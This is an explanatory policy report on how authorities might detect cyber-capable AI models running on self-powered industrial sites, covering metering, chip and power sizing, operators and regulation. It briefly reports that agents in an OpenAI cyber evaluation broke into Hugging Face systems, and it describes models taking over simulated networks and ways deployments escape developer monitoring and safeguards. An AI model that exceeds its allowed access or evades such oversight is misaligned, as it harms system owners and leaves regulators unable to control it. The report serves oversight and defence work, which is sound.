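# Detecting cyber-capable frontier AI deployed behind the meter at industrial sites

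## What behind-the-meter AI deployment means

Behind-the-meter AI deployment means running AI models on computers powered by generators on the customer's side of the utility meter. The generators may be gas turbines, piston engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. The computers may fill a whole campus or a single building at a factory. The arrangement has spread quickly in the United States since 2024, mostly because a company can often get its own power plant sooner than a grid connection.

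Behind-the-meter deployment matters for security because some AI models can now find and exploit software flaws with little human help, and a government may want to know where such models run. Utility records would normally point to large computing sites, but they can miss a site that generates its own power. As of December 2026, no hidden deployment of this kind is publicly known, so evidence on how an authority might find one comes from related work: tracking openly announced data centers, energy reporting, tracing chips, and investigating cyberattacks.

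### The meter and the power

An electricity meter counts the energy that passes between the utility's wires and the customer's. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) treats the meter as a boundary, with substations, pylons and public power plants in front of it and the project's own switchgear, batteries and generators behind it. Power that a site both makes and uses never crosses that boundary, so the meter registers only the net load, which is the site's total use minus its own generation. A factory that uses 30 megawatts and makes 25 looks to its utility like a 5-megawatt customer.

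A kilowatt (kW) is a thousand watts, roughly the draw of a small electric heater. A megawatt (MW) is a thousand kilowatts, enough for 800 to 1,000 homes by the rule of thumb in Scenic Hudson's *Renewable Energy Terms Definitions* (2019). A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. These units measure the rate at which energy is produced or used. A 1 MW load that runs for an hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh) of energy.

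A data center's size may be given as IT capacity or generating capacity, and people often confuse the two. IT capacity is the power that the computers are designed to draw, excluding cooling. Generating capacity is the power that the plant can produce. Where the plant powers the whole site, generating capacity is larger because the plant must also run the cooling and keep some generators in reserve. Holbrook and colleagues put the IT capacity of OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, at 1.4 GW. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a mid-2026 study by the market-research firm Cleanview, gives 2.58 GW for the engines planned there.

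On-site generation means making electricity where it is used, with or without a grid connection. Some sites import grid power while running their own generators. Others can export surplus power but have no right to import. An islanded site has no working connection to the public grid, either because nobody built one or because the operator has opened the breaker. Holbrook and colleagues complain that the industry uses "off-grid", "islanded" and "behind-the-meter" interchangeably, and the press does too. Many sites called "off-grid" have an existing or planned grid connection.

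### The chips and the model

AI accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic that AI models need. COMPASS's *On-Site Power Generation Technologies Reshaping the Future of Data Centers*, a white paper from a University of Texas research consortium, describes the two best-known families: graphics processing units (GPUs), originally built to draw images, and Google's tensor processing units. The Nvidia H100, a GPU, is a common reference point for measuring computing capacity.

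A model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable chips. Developers of open-weight models publish the file for anyone to download, but most of the strongest models stay on their developers' servers.

Training produces a model's weights by passing enormous amounts of data through thousands of accelerators. Inference is running the finished model. Thomas argues that on-site power suits training better, because a training run can save its progress and resume after an outage, whereas an outage during inference cuts off paying customers. That reasoning applies to commercial services. An operator who runs a model privately has no customers to lose and could tolerate an unreliable supply. They also don't need a training campus, only the weights and enough accelerators for inference.

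A cyber-capable deployment is a running model, together with its tools and computing power, that can carry out serious cyber operations largely on its own. Which models are this capable and who holds them are separate questions from where the electricity comes from.

### Three kinds of site

The phrase "behind-the-meter AI" covers places that have little in common physically.

The behind-the-meter deployments that get the most news coverage are purpose-built AI campuses with their own power plants. By Thomas's count, xAI's Colossus 1 and 2, on the border of Tennessee and Mississippi, had 1,498 MW of gas turbines running in mid-2026. Satellite images show nearly 60 turbines across the two sites. Campuses like this are already known, so the open questions are about what their computers do.

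Computers can also be hosted at a working industrial plant, where they would add to a large load that was already there. Refineries, chemical works and paper mills have made their own electricity for decades, and grid operators have categories for them. The New York grid operator, NYISO, has a *Behind-the-Meter Net Generation* rule for generators that routinely serve a "host load" and have capacity left over. Public examples of computing at such plants are scarce. The closest may be a data center in Sparks, Nevada, which the developer Crusoe runs with Redwood Materials, a battery recycler. Holbrook and colleagues report that it has operated since June 2025 on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used electric-vehicle batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe put its availability over seven months at 99.2%, which would come to about 70 hours of downtime in a year, compared with about 6 hours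 for the average US grid supply. The example is imperfect because the partners built this power system for the computers and announced it openly, but it shows that a few megawatts of AI computing can run beside an industrial business without a turbine on site.

A crypto mine being converted to AI use already has transformers, heavy wiring and cooling. Bitcoin-mining chips perform one fixed calculation and cannot run AI models, so conversion means replacing the machines and usually improving the cooling and the network link. The building's exterior may change much less. Data Center Frontier's *Land & Expand* (2026) reported new agreements in December involving Hut 8 and Giga Energy, both with roots in bitcoin mining. Many mines buy their power from the grid, and converting one does not put it behind the meter. This report is concerned with mines that have their own generators, such as those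 at gas fields.

### Where the definition strains

A site may be behind the meter for only part of its life. The local utility told Vantage Data Centers that a grid connection for its site in Sterling, Virginia, was many years away, so the company trucked in eight gas turbines. According to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, the turbines have supplied all of the site's power since September 2025, and Vantage plans to join the grid eventually. Once the utility carries the load and the turbines become emergency backup, the meter will record the full load and the site will no longer be behind the meter.

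A data center can run for years before it connects to the grid. Meta's data center in El Paso, Texas, will run for its first five years on 813 small gas generators with no grid supply. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) warns that many "temporary" plants may keep running for economic reasons after a grid link becomes available.

Backup generators alone do not make a site a behind-the-meter deployment. Most data centers have diesel generators on the customer's side of the meter but run on grid power day to day.

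Mixed supply is harder to classify, because some sites with generation behind the meter remain visible to the utility. Holbrook and colleagues give two examples. A 1,000 MW data center with 250 MW of its own generation still imports 750 MW at full load, so its utility knows that a very large customer is there. If the same data center has 1,200 MW of generation and a 250 MW import limit, the meter may register anything from 250 MW down to nothing, and the site could drop out of the utility's view.

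A site with a behind-the-meter data center can even export power. In Freestone County, Texas, regulators approved an arrangement that nets a 760 MW data center against a 1,099 MW gas plant. If both ran at full capacity, the boundary meter would record 339 MW leaving the site, as it would for a mid-sized power station with no data center. The authorities know about this data center because state rules required a review. Legal definitions classify such cases differently. PJM's *Behind The Meter Generation Redlines* (2026), draft tariff language from the largest US grid operator, excludes any part of a generator's capacity that counts as a capacity resource for the grid, so only part of a generator may qualify as behind-the-meter generation.

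An AI deployment is behind the meter if its electricity reaches the computers without passing through a utility's meter. This includes islanded sites, which have no meter at all. Ownership of the power plant is a poor test. COMPASS defines behind-the-meter generation as customer-owned, but the pipeline company Williams is building plants for Meta under long-term service contracts, and the supplier VoltaGrid sells data centers electricity rather than equipment. The plant and the data center also don't have to share a plot of land. The power plant for Colossus 2 is in Mississippi, a few hundred meters from the data center in Tennessee.

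### How much there is, and why

Cleanview's figures are the most detailed public ones. In mid-2026 it had counted about 90 GW announced, 1.1 GW under construction and 2 GW operating at four sites. In October, Thomas (2026) reported over 100 GW of announced capacity in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* and introduced a tracker of more than 100 gas plants. A *MIT Technology Review* article of November 24, summarized in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), put the announced total above 115 GW and cited newer Cleanview figures of 15.8 GW under construction and 4.9 GW operating, or about 4% of the announced total.

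Some of the jump in construction may come from how capacity was counted. The mid-2026 study listed 1.1 GW of generation under construction, but 7.8 GW in projects where work on any part of the data center was under way. Cleanview has since moved to tracking each generating unit separately.

Other trackers use different criteria. BloombergNEF counts 181 GW of proposed gas plants beside data centers worldwide, including 165 GW in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). Holbrook and colleagues count only binding equipment orders and reach 75 GW. They also expect about 3 GW of IT capacity to be running behind the meter by the end of 2026, which is compatible with Cleanview's 4.9 GW of generators once cooling and reserve machines are subtracted. Only a smaller subset of projects is trying to run large campuses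 mostly on its own supply, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026).

These totals provide little information about small sites. Cleanview finds projects through permits, company filings, press releases and satellite images, and the smallest of the four operating sites it counted in mid-2026 had 132 MW. A few megawatts of accelerators at a chemical plant would not change any of these figures.

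Developers build their own power plants mainly for speed. Thomas found that a grid connection in northern Virginia can take up to seven years, and a year of waiting is very expensive. Microsoft agreed to pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of computing in New Jersey, or $11.6 million per megawatt per year. Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of an islanded power plant at roughly $5 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity, or five to six months of rent at Microsoft's price. They estimate that a model developer could earn $100 billion a year from a gigawatt of inference, enough to pay for the plant in about 20 days. Even at Microsoft's price, a company that can open two years early will accept costly and inefficient generators. In *Buying Time, Burning Gas* (2026), the economist Meredith Fowlie similarly interprets the premium that firms pay for off-grid power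 as a measure of what speed is worth to them.

Developers rarely cite secrecy as a reason for building behind the meter, but doing so does make their sites less visible. Business Report's *Data centers need power now. Natural gas is filling the gap* notes that they can permit and build these plants without approval from a utility or grid operator, and *AI Data Centers Go Off the Grid* says they avoid oversight as well as delay. One of the largest such plants in the country, at the data center company Novva's campus in West Jordan, Utah, began running in 2026 with almost no media attention. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* reports that analysts had to piece together clues to link a planned 7.5 GW plant in Texas to Amazon. Neither case shows any sign of an attempt to deceive a government. A site is undeclared only if nobody has reported its computing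 capacity to the authority that wants to know about it, and many behind-the-meter sites have filed everything the law requires.

### What an authority would have to establish

In the Amazon case, analysts knew about a power plant before they knew whose computers it would feed. Confirming a suspected cyber-capable deployment would take more information, because an authority would have to establish six separate facts.

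1. A large electrical load exists at the site. Generators, fuel deliveries and waste heat bear on this, as do utility records where there are any.
2. The load is computing. An electric furnace or a bank of compressors can draw just as much, so the evidence has to come from things such as cooling equipment, building layout and the way the load varies over time.
3. The computers hold AI accelerators, as opposed to mining chips or ordinary servers. Purchase and shipping records can support this, and so can a look inside the racks.
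4. The accelerators run a particular model. The hardware does not settle this, because the same chips can run a weather forecast in the morning and a language model in the afternoon. The evidence lies in the machines' memory, storage and logs, or with people who work there.
5. That model is seriously cyber-capable. Testers can measure this anywhere if they have a copy of the weights and know which tools the operator has attached. For an unmodified open-weight model they need not visit the site at all.
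6. The operator uses it in a given way. The same model can find flaws so that a defender can patch them or so that an intruder can exploit them. Task records, testimony and traces on victims' networks are what tell these apart.

An analyst who is 80% confident of each of the six facts on the list, given the ones before it, is only about 26% confident of all six. Some of the evidence also goes out of date faster than the rest. A power plant stays in place for years and accelerators usually stay for at least months, but an operator can swap one set of weights for another in minutes, so proof that a model was running one day is weak evidence that it was still running the next.

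An investigation may start with a cyberattack rather than a suspicious site. The attack may show signs of AI use without revealing where the AI is running. Investigators then have to work backwards to a building, and they may not connect its power plant to the case until the end, even though a satellite could have shown it to them on the first day.

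## Who could run a seriously cyber-capable model on an industrial site

In April 2026, a model completed a simulated attack on a small company network for the first time in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). By December, an open-weight model could take over better-defended simulated networks, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Many kinds of operator could therefore run such a model at an industrial site, from the company that built it to someone who downloaded it, and they differ most in who else would know they were running it.

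### What counts as serious capability

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that specify which model abilities require extra safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, compares six developers' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. Most are variations on two abilities: helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and carrying out a whole attack without human help. The second is closer to what an authority would be looking for, since a cyber-capable deployment carries out most of an attack itself.

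Meta's first cyber threshold is unusually concrete. A model reaches it if it can automate the full takeover of a company-sized network that follows best practice, such as keeping all its software patched. OpenAI has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches Critical if it can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working exploits with no human involved. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. These definitions leave a lot to judgment. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers haven't agreed on how much help is "significant" or on what best-practice security means.

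OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first Critical model. Outside testers have since published two sets of relevant results.

The first comes from a cyber range, a simulated network that a model tries to take over. AISI spent five months building its hardest one, Zero Energy, which follows many good defensive practices and has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts and costs. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that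 finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429.

Results on real products were more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on the tests, covers 226 challenges on current software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system. But it solved none of the challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

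That finding is awkward for OpenAI because its Critical level concerns hardened targets. OpenAI reports that the model fully compromised a hardened browser in its own expert-led tests, and AISI said its results support the Critical rating. Part of the disagreement is probably over what "hardened" means.

An authority can decide which deployments matter without settling this. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, none of which exploited new weaknesses. A model well short of Critical can evidently do damage. A reasonable bar, close to Meta's, is that the model, with its tools, can on its own take over a company network that has ordinary good defenses.

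### Why a building is not cyber-capable

The same weights can meet that bar in one deployment but not in another. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can do these things "with the right tools and access". The tools are programs that let a model run commands, test its own work and keep track of a long task. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that risk should be judged for the full system, including the model, the software that controls it, its tools and its autonomy. Booz Allen sells cyber services and benefits when the threat looks large, but its argument fits the NCSC's account of attackers combining ready-made hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

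How far a model gets in an attack also depends on how much computing it can use. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and varied how much computing each could use during an attack. Each tenfold increase in computing produced roughly the same amount of extra progress, and the researchers saw no plateau. An operator can therefore make up for a weaker model, to some extent, by letting it work longer. An operator who owns the accelerators and gas engines pays mostly for fuel during that extra time, whereas a commercial service would charge for every hour.

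Safeguards limit what members of the public can do with these models, but AISI switched off the cyber safeguards for its Zero Energy tests, so the results don't reflect those limits. OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests, and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses software to look for misuse and sets stricter limits on accounts it considers risky. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without the monitoring or account limits, and can often train the refusals away.

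Even a model's name is an unreliable guide to its capability. In May 2026, AISI tested a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that had the same name as the earlier one. The newer version completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The building's power, cooling and accelerators limit which models can run there and how fast. Everything else that makes a deployment cyber-capable is software or a choice by the operator. The next section works out the minimum hardware needed.

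### How far open-weight models lag

In AISI's tests, closed models, which run on their developers' servers, have consistently been the most capable at cyber tasks. A given level of ability therefore stays under a developer's control until the best open-weight models reach it.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, matched closed models released four months earlier on a set of 70 short tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, used a separate index and found a similar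 lag for the later GLM-5.3.

The newest evidence, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026), found that the gap between open-weight models and the closed frontier had "broadly held". The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. It performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier in June, so the lag was about four months to release and five until anyone could download the weights.

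Kimi K3.1 Pro appears to be a large improvement on Kimi K3, which came out in July. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on only one simulated network, The Last Ones, which it completed in 1 of 10 attempts (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on better-defended networks. The counts for Kimi K3.1 Pro in the table below are AISI's, as reported in Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*.

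| AISI's simulated network | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: small company, weak defenses | Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 runs | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 |
| Doing Life: company with baseline defenses such as antivirus | Mythos 5: 2 of 10 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: stronger defenses, no planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: none |

Ten runs are too few to rank Kimi K3.1 Pro above Mythos 5, but the last row shows a clear difference. A lag of a few months can mean a large gap in ability when the best models are improving this quickly. The Last Ones is also a lenient test, with a planted route, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that completes it may still fail against a real company.

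If the lag stays at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model comparable to GPT-6 Astra would appear between about January and April 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and AISI warned in July that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that closed models had made in the spring. An open-weight model had repeated that jump by December.

Price is unlikely to deter anyone. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). The model refused none of the tasks, so AISI didn't need to modify or jailbreak it.

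### The possible operators

A developer that runs its own model on its own campus is the most visible operator. The campus is public knowledge, and hundreds of employees may know what it is for. Outsiders know much less about models that the developer hasn't released. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, about a week before OpenAI launched it. Until a developer invites testers in, its own staff may be the only people who know that a model exists or where it runs. Unreleased models can also cause trouble, as they did in July when agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face.

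Some customers license a closed model to run on their own premises. Google, for example, sells a version of Gemini for hardware in a customer's data center. The developer knows about every such installation because it has to deliver the model and sign a contract, and the hardware supplier will usually know too. It is harder for the developer to know what the customer does with the model, because developers of closed models normally detect misuse by monitoring requests to their own servers. If the customer's machines have no outside connection, the developer may know only that the model is installed there.

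An operator can run an open-weight model without a contract or account with the developer, and without anyone outside the site knowing. A website that hosts the weights may record who downloaded them, but people can pass copies on, and AISI notes that these can run on private systems "beyond monitoring". The developer cannot withdraw the model or ban a user. An open-weight model is the easiest option for a small operator at a factory or a former crypto mine. Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, but such an operator can already get one as capable as the best closed model was in June.

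Someone with stolen weights could run a model that no outsider is supposed to have, without waiting out the lag. The thieves and whoever paid them would know about it. The developer might notice the theft and report it, but would probably not know where the copy went. The developer's records would therefore help least in the case where a government would most want to find the building.

A state program can build, license, download or steal its model. Some part of that government will know where the model runs, but secrecy rules may keep the information from everyone else. A civilian regulator could come across an unexplained site that belongs to its own country's armed forces. The regulator would depend on intelligence agencies to learn about a foreign program. The Frontier Model Forum points out that developers' frameworks mostly set thresholds for how much a model helps low-skilled attackers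 and rarely discuss state-backed groups, although these groups may be able to do the most harm.

Someone other than the site's owner may run the model. A refinery owner who rents out a building and sells power to the tenant knows who signed the lease and how much electricity the machines use. But there is no particular reason for the owner to know which model they run, or for the tenant to disclose it.

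### What governments already learn about models

Governments learn a good deal about what advanced models can do from the main rules that cover them. None of these rules clearly requires a developer to say where a model runs, and they provide almost no information about where copies are.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes the most detailed duties. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including the model's design, the computing used to train it and its known or estimated energy consumption. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The documentation covers the model as a whole, so its energy figure doesn't identify any site. The Commission can request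 more information, presumably including locations, but the Act doesn't require providers to volunteer them. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, which excludes most state programs.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Those earning over $500 million a year must also publish a safety framework and send the state's emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. The summaries give California some insight into deployments on a developer's own campus, but not the address. All developers under the law must report "critical safety incidents". The theft of model weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury, so a theft that causes neither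 could go unreported.

The US federal arrangement is harder to describe. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and said it did not require licensing. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again on July 1. An October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials ask where a model will run, or what would happen to a developer that declined to answer.

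All three arrangements deal with the companies that develop models. A factory owner who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro and runs it unchanged is not a developer, so the owner generally has no duty under any of them to report that the model is on site.

### Whether governments should want to know more

Supporters of wider disclosure can argue that it would help after an attack, because investigators with a list of declared deployments could quickly contact those operators, ask for their logs and concentrate on whatever remained unexplained. Officials could also warn operators when testers found that a model was more dangerous than expected. The argument is stronger for open-weight models, since no developer can switch off a copy at a site. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

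However, running one of these models is usually lawful, and there are ordinary reasons to do it privately. AISI's list of benefits includes keeping data away from the model's provider and having a model that the provider can't change or discontinue. A chemical company with secret process data might care about both. There appears to be no public count of private deployments, so the share that is harmless is unknown, but legitimate uses are common enough that an authority should expect most of the sites it finds to be using the models legitimately.

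Many operators of such models may be defenders, so a model's high score on a cyber test is poor evidence that its operator has bad intent. Over two weeks, AISI used several frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform, and its staff found and fixed several real problems. OpenAI reserves GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber abilities for selected testers and defenders, so a security team may lawfully have a more capable version than the public does.

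A general register would have practical problems too. Criminals would not sign up, and thieves could use the register to find buildings that hold copies of closed models.

A narrower rule looks easier to defend. It would require developers of the most capable closed models to keep a confidential record of every site that holds the weights and show it to the government on request. This would add little burden, since developers need this information anyway to protect the weights, and the record would cover their own campuses and licensed customers. It would not cover open-weight or stolen copies, which no developer could list, so an authority looking for those would have to start with the chips, the electricity or the attacks.

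## How small such a deployment can be

A single server with eight current chips can run one of the strongest open-weight models and draws about 16 kW, less than 0.01% of the load at a 200 MW industrial plant. Extra power mainly lets an operator run more copies of the model at once, which a campaign against thousands of targets would need but an attack on one company might not.

### From model size to chips

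To run a large model at a useful speed, an operator has to fit its weights into the accelerators' own fast memory. This sets a minimum number of chips:

number of chips ≥ (parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory) ÷ memory per chip

Parameters are the individual numbers in the weights. Each can take up two bytes, one byte or half a byte, depending on how coarsely the developer rounds it. Working memory mostly holds intermediate results for text the model has already read, so that it doesn't have to process that text again.

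Developers of closed models rarely publish their sizes, so this example uses an assumed model of one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. Its weights need 1,000 gigabytes (GB) of memory. An H100 has 80 GB, so the weights alone need 13 chips. H100s normally come in servers of eight. Two servers have 1,280 GB, which leaves 280 GB for working memory.

Rounding a model's parameters so that each takes up less memory can halve the number of chips needed to run it. vLLM (2026), a project that makes widely used software for running models, needed four of NVIDIA's GB300 chips to run the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 at one byte per parameter and two at half a byte.

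Too little working memory can also prevent a model from running at all. The weights of Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, take up about 555 GB. They fit in the 564 GB on four H200 chips, but Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6 REAM-25%* reports that this leaves no usable working memory. The page offers a version cut to about 422 GB, but recommends the full model where there is enough hardware because its quality is higher.

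Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a more relevant example. *Kimi K3*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which the model uses 104 billion for each token (a short piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word). The number used per token affects speed, but the total determines how much memory the model needs, because it may need any of its parameters for the next token.

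Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1,400 GB at half a byte each. The cloud company Hyperstack measured 1,561 GB, because Moonshot stores some parts of the model at higher precision. The official minimum is one server with eight NVIDIA B300 chips, which have about 2,300 GB of memory in total. vLLM's setup guide, *Kimi K3*, also covers two H200 servers. Hyperstack ran the model on 32 of the older H100s, in four servers, and it was ready for use eleven minutes after the software started.

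A stolen closed model might need hardware similar to Kimi K3's. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) put Kimi K3 in the same size range as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5. Anthropic hasn't published those sizes, so this is an outside estimate.

### From chips to power and heat

An H100 draws up to 0.7 kW, but a server also has processors, memory, fans and network equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating the size of data centers multiplies chip power by 1.74 to account for these when better figures are unavailable. For the 16 H100s running the assumed trillion-parameter model, 16 × 0.7 kW × 1.74 is about 20 kW, or 0.01% of a 200 MW load.

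Cooling and electrical losses add to the servers' power demand. Epoch AI assumes that a site's peak demand is 1.2 times its IT power for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 times for everyone else. At 1.4 times, the two servers need about 27 kW. Almost all of that power becomes heat, about as much as 27 small electric heaters produce.

NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a current rack-scale system, joins 72 chips so that they can work almost as one machine. Each chip has 288 GB of memory, according to SemiAnalysis, so the rack has about 20,700 GB. The trillion-parameter model would need four of the chips, and the rack could hold 13 copies of Kimi K3's weights. The rack draws about 140 kW at full load, or 160 kW with Epoch AI's allowance for other IT equipment. That is 0.08% of the plant's load. The rack needs liquid cooling because the heat is concentrated in a cabinet the size of a large refrigerator.

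An operator who wants a smaller installation can buy a single B300 server instead. It draws about 14 kW, or 16 kW with the same allowance. The 32 H100s that Hyperstack used for the same model would draw about 39 kW.

### What more power buys

An agent is a running copy of a model that uses tools to work through a task. One set of chips can serve many agents at once because the chips can process requests from different agents together, and each agent spends part of its time waiting for its tools.

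Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a test of how many agents a system can support. The benchmarking firm replays recorded programming sessions and adds agents until responses become too slow. NVIDIA reports that a GB300 chip supports 57.5 agents and an H200 supports 1.4 when the model DeepSeek V4 Pro writes 30 tokens per second for each agent. The published per-megawatt figures are higher than a real site could reach because they count only the power used by the chips and their memory. The table below therefore starts from the per-chip figures and adds the power used by the rest of the IT equipment.

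The GB300 result comes from a full rack, which a site with 20 or 100 kW couldn't power. The first two rows therefore use a result from Quilici and colleagues, who ran 384 agent sessions at once on one B300 server with the same model. The last column uses speeds for the larger Kimi K3 from SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3*, which gives 6,083 tokens per second for a B300 and 8,047 for a GB300. Most of these tokens are input the model has already processed. An attempt here means 100 million tokens, the limit AISI and CAISI set for each attack on The Last Ones, a simulated network.

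| IT capacity | Chips | H100-equivalents | Agents at once (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | Attempts per day (Kimi K3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kW | 8 (one server) | 18 | 380 | 42 |
| 100 kW | 48 (six servers) | 110 | 2,300 | 250 |
| 1 MW | 432 (six racks) | 1,100 | 25,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 MW | 4,464 (62 racks) | 11,000 | 260,000 | 31,000 |
| 100 MW | 45,000 (625 racks) | 110,000 | 2.6 million | 310,000 |

These are estimates for well-tuned systems, and an ordinary operator would probably get less. The agent counts depend on how much text each agent must keep in working memory. Requests in Artificial Analysis' test averaged about 27,000 tokens of input, whereas the median in Quilici and colleagues' DeepSeek runs was 88,000. A long network attack probably needs closer to the second amount. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a weak attacker by current standards, and did not get as far on The Last Ones as a closed model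 released seven months earlier.

With H200s, 20 kW would power 16 chips and about 22 agents, and a megawatt would power about 820 chips and 1,100 agents. In these tests, a megawatt of GB300s supported more than 20 times as many agents as a megawatt of H200s, but it has only about a third more peak arithmetic speed, which is the measure Epoch AI uses to define H100-equivalents. Memory, software and the links between chips account for much of the gap, so a count of H100-equivalents is a poor guide to how many agents a site can run.

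### Why training needs a much larger site

DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would need eight years to do that many, and about 200 years to reach 10^26, where California's law begins to apply.

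Developers therefore train their best models on many thousands of chips. Epoch AI estimates 147 MW per building for OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, more than 5,000 times the power of the two-server example with its cooling. An operator who downloads or steals a finished model doesn't need the chips and power used to train it.

This is a problem for rules based on size. Scher and colleagues propose an international ban on keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit is low compared with what frontier training needs, but two H100 servers would be exactly at it and could still run the trillion-parameter model. A B300 server running Kimi K3 would be just over the limit.

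Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss exempting sites with few chips from monitoring, but warn that even fairly small sites may matter because an operator could spread a training run across many of them. Their example of a small-to-medium site has 5,000 chips, hundreds of times as many as a model like Kimi K3 needs for inference. They think monitoring all inference would be difficult, because inspectors would have to know about every copy of the model before they could monitor it. Their most promising suggestion is to keep the weights inside a closely watched data center, which can't work for weights that anyone can download.

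### How the power needed is falling

Newer chips do much more inference with the same power. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 system processes up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as the H200 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as many on Kimi K3. For its next system, Vera Rubin, it reports a further increase of up to 30 times on DeepSeek V4 Pro. NVIDIA measured the Vera Rubin result itself using SemiAnalysis's test, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result.

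These are a seller's best-case figures and shouldn't be multiplied together. The advantage depends heavily on how fast each agent has to run. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, a GB300 chip processes 112 times as many tokens as an H200 when each user gets 212 tokens per second, but 43 times as many at 318. Software explains part of the gap. Quilici and colleagues note that neither NVIDIA nor vLLM's maintainers have focused on optimizing Kimi K3 for the H200's generation of chips. Better software could therefore make old chips more useful without new hardware arriving at the site.

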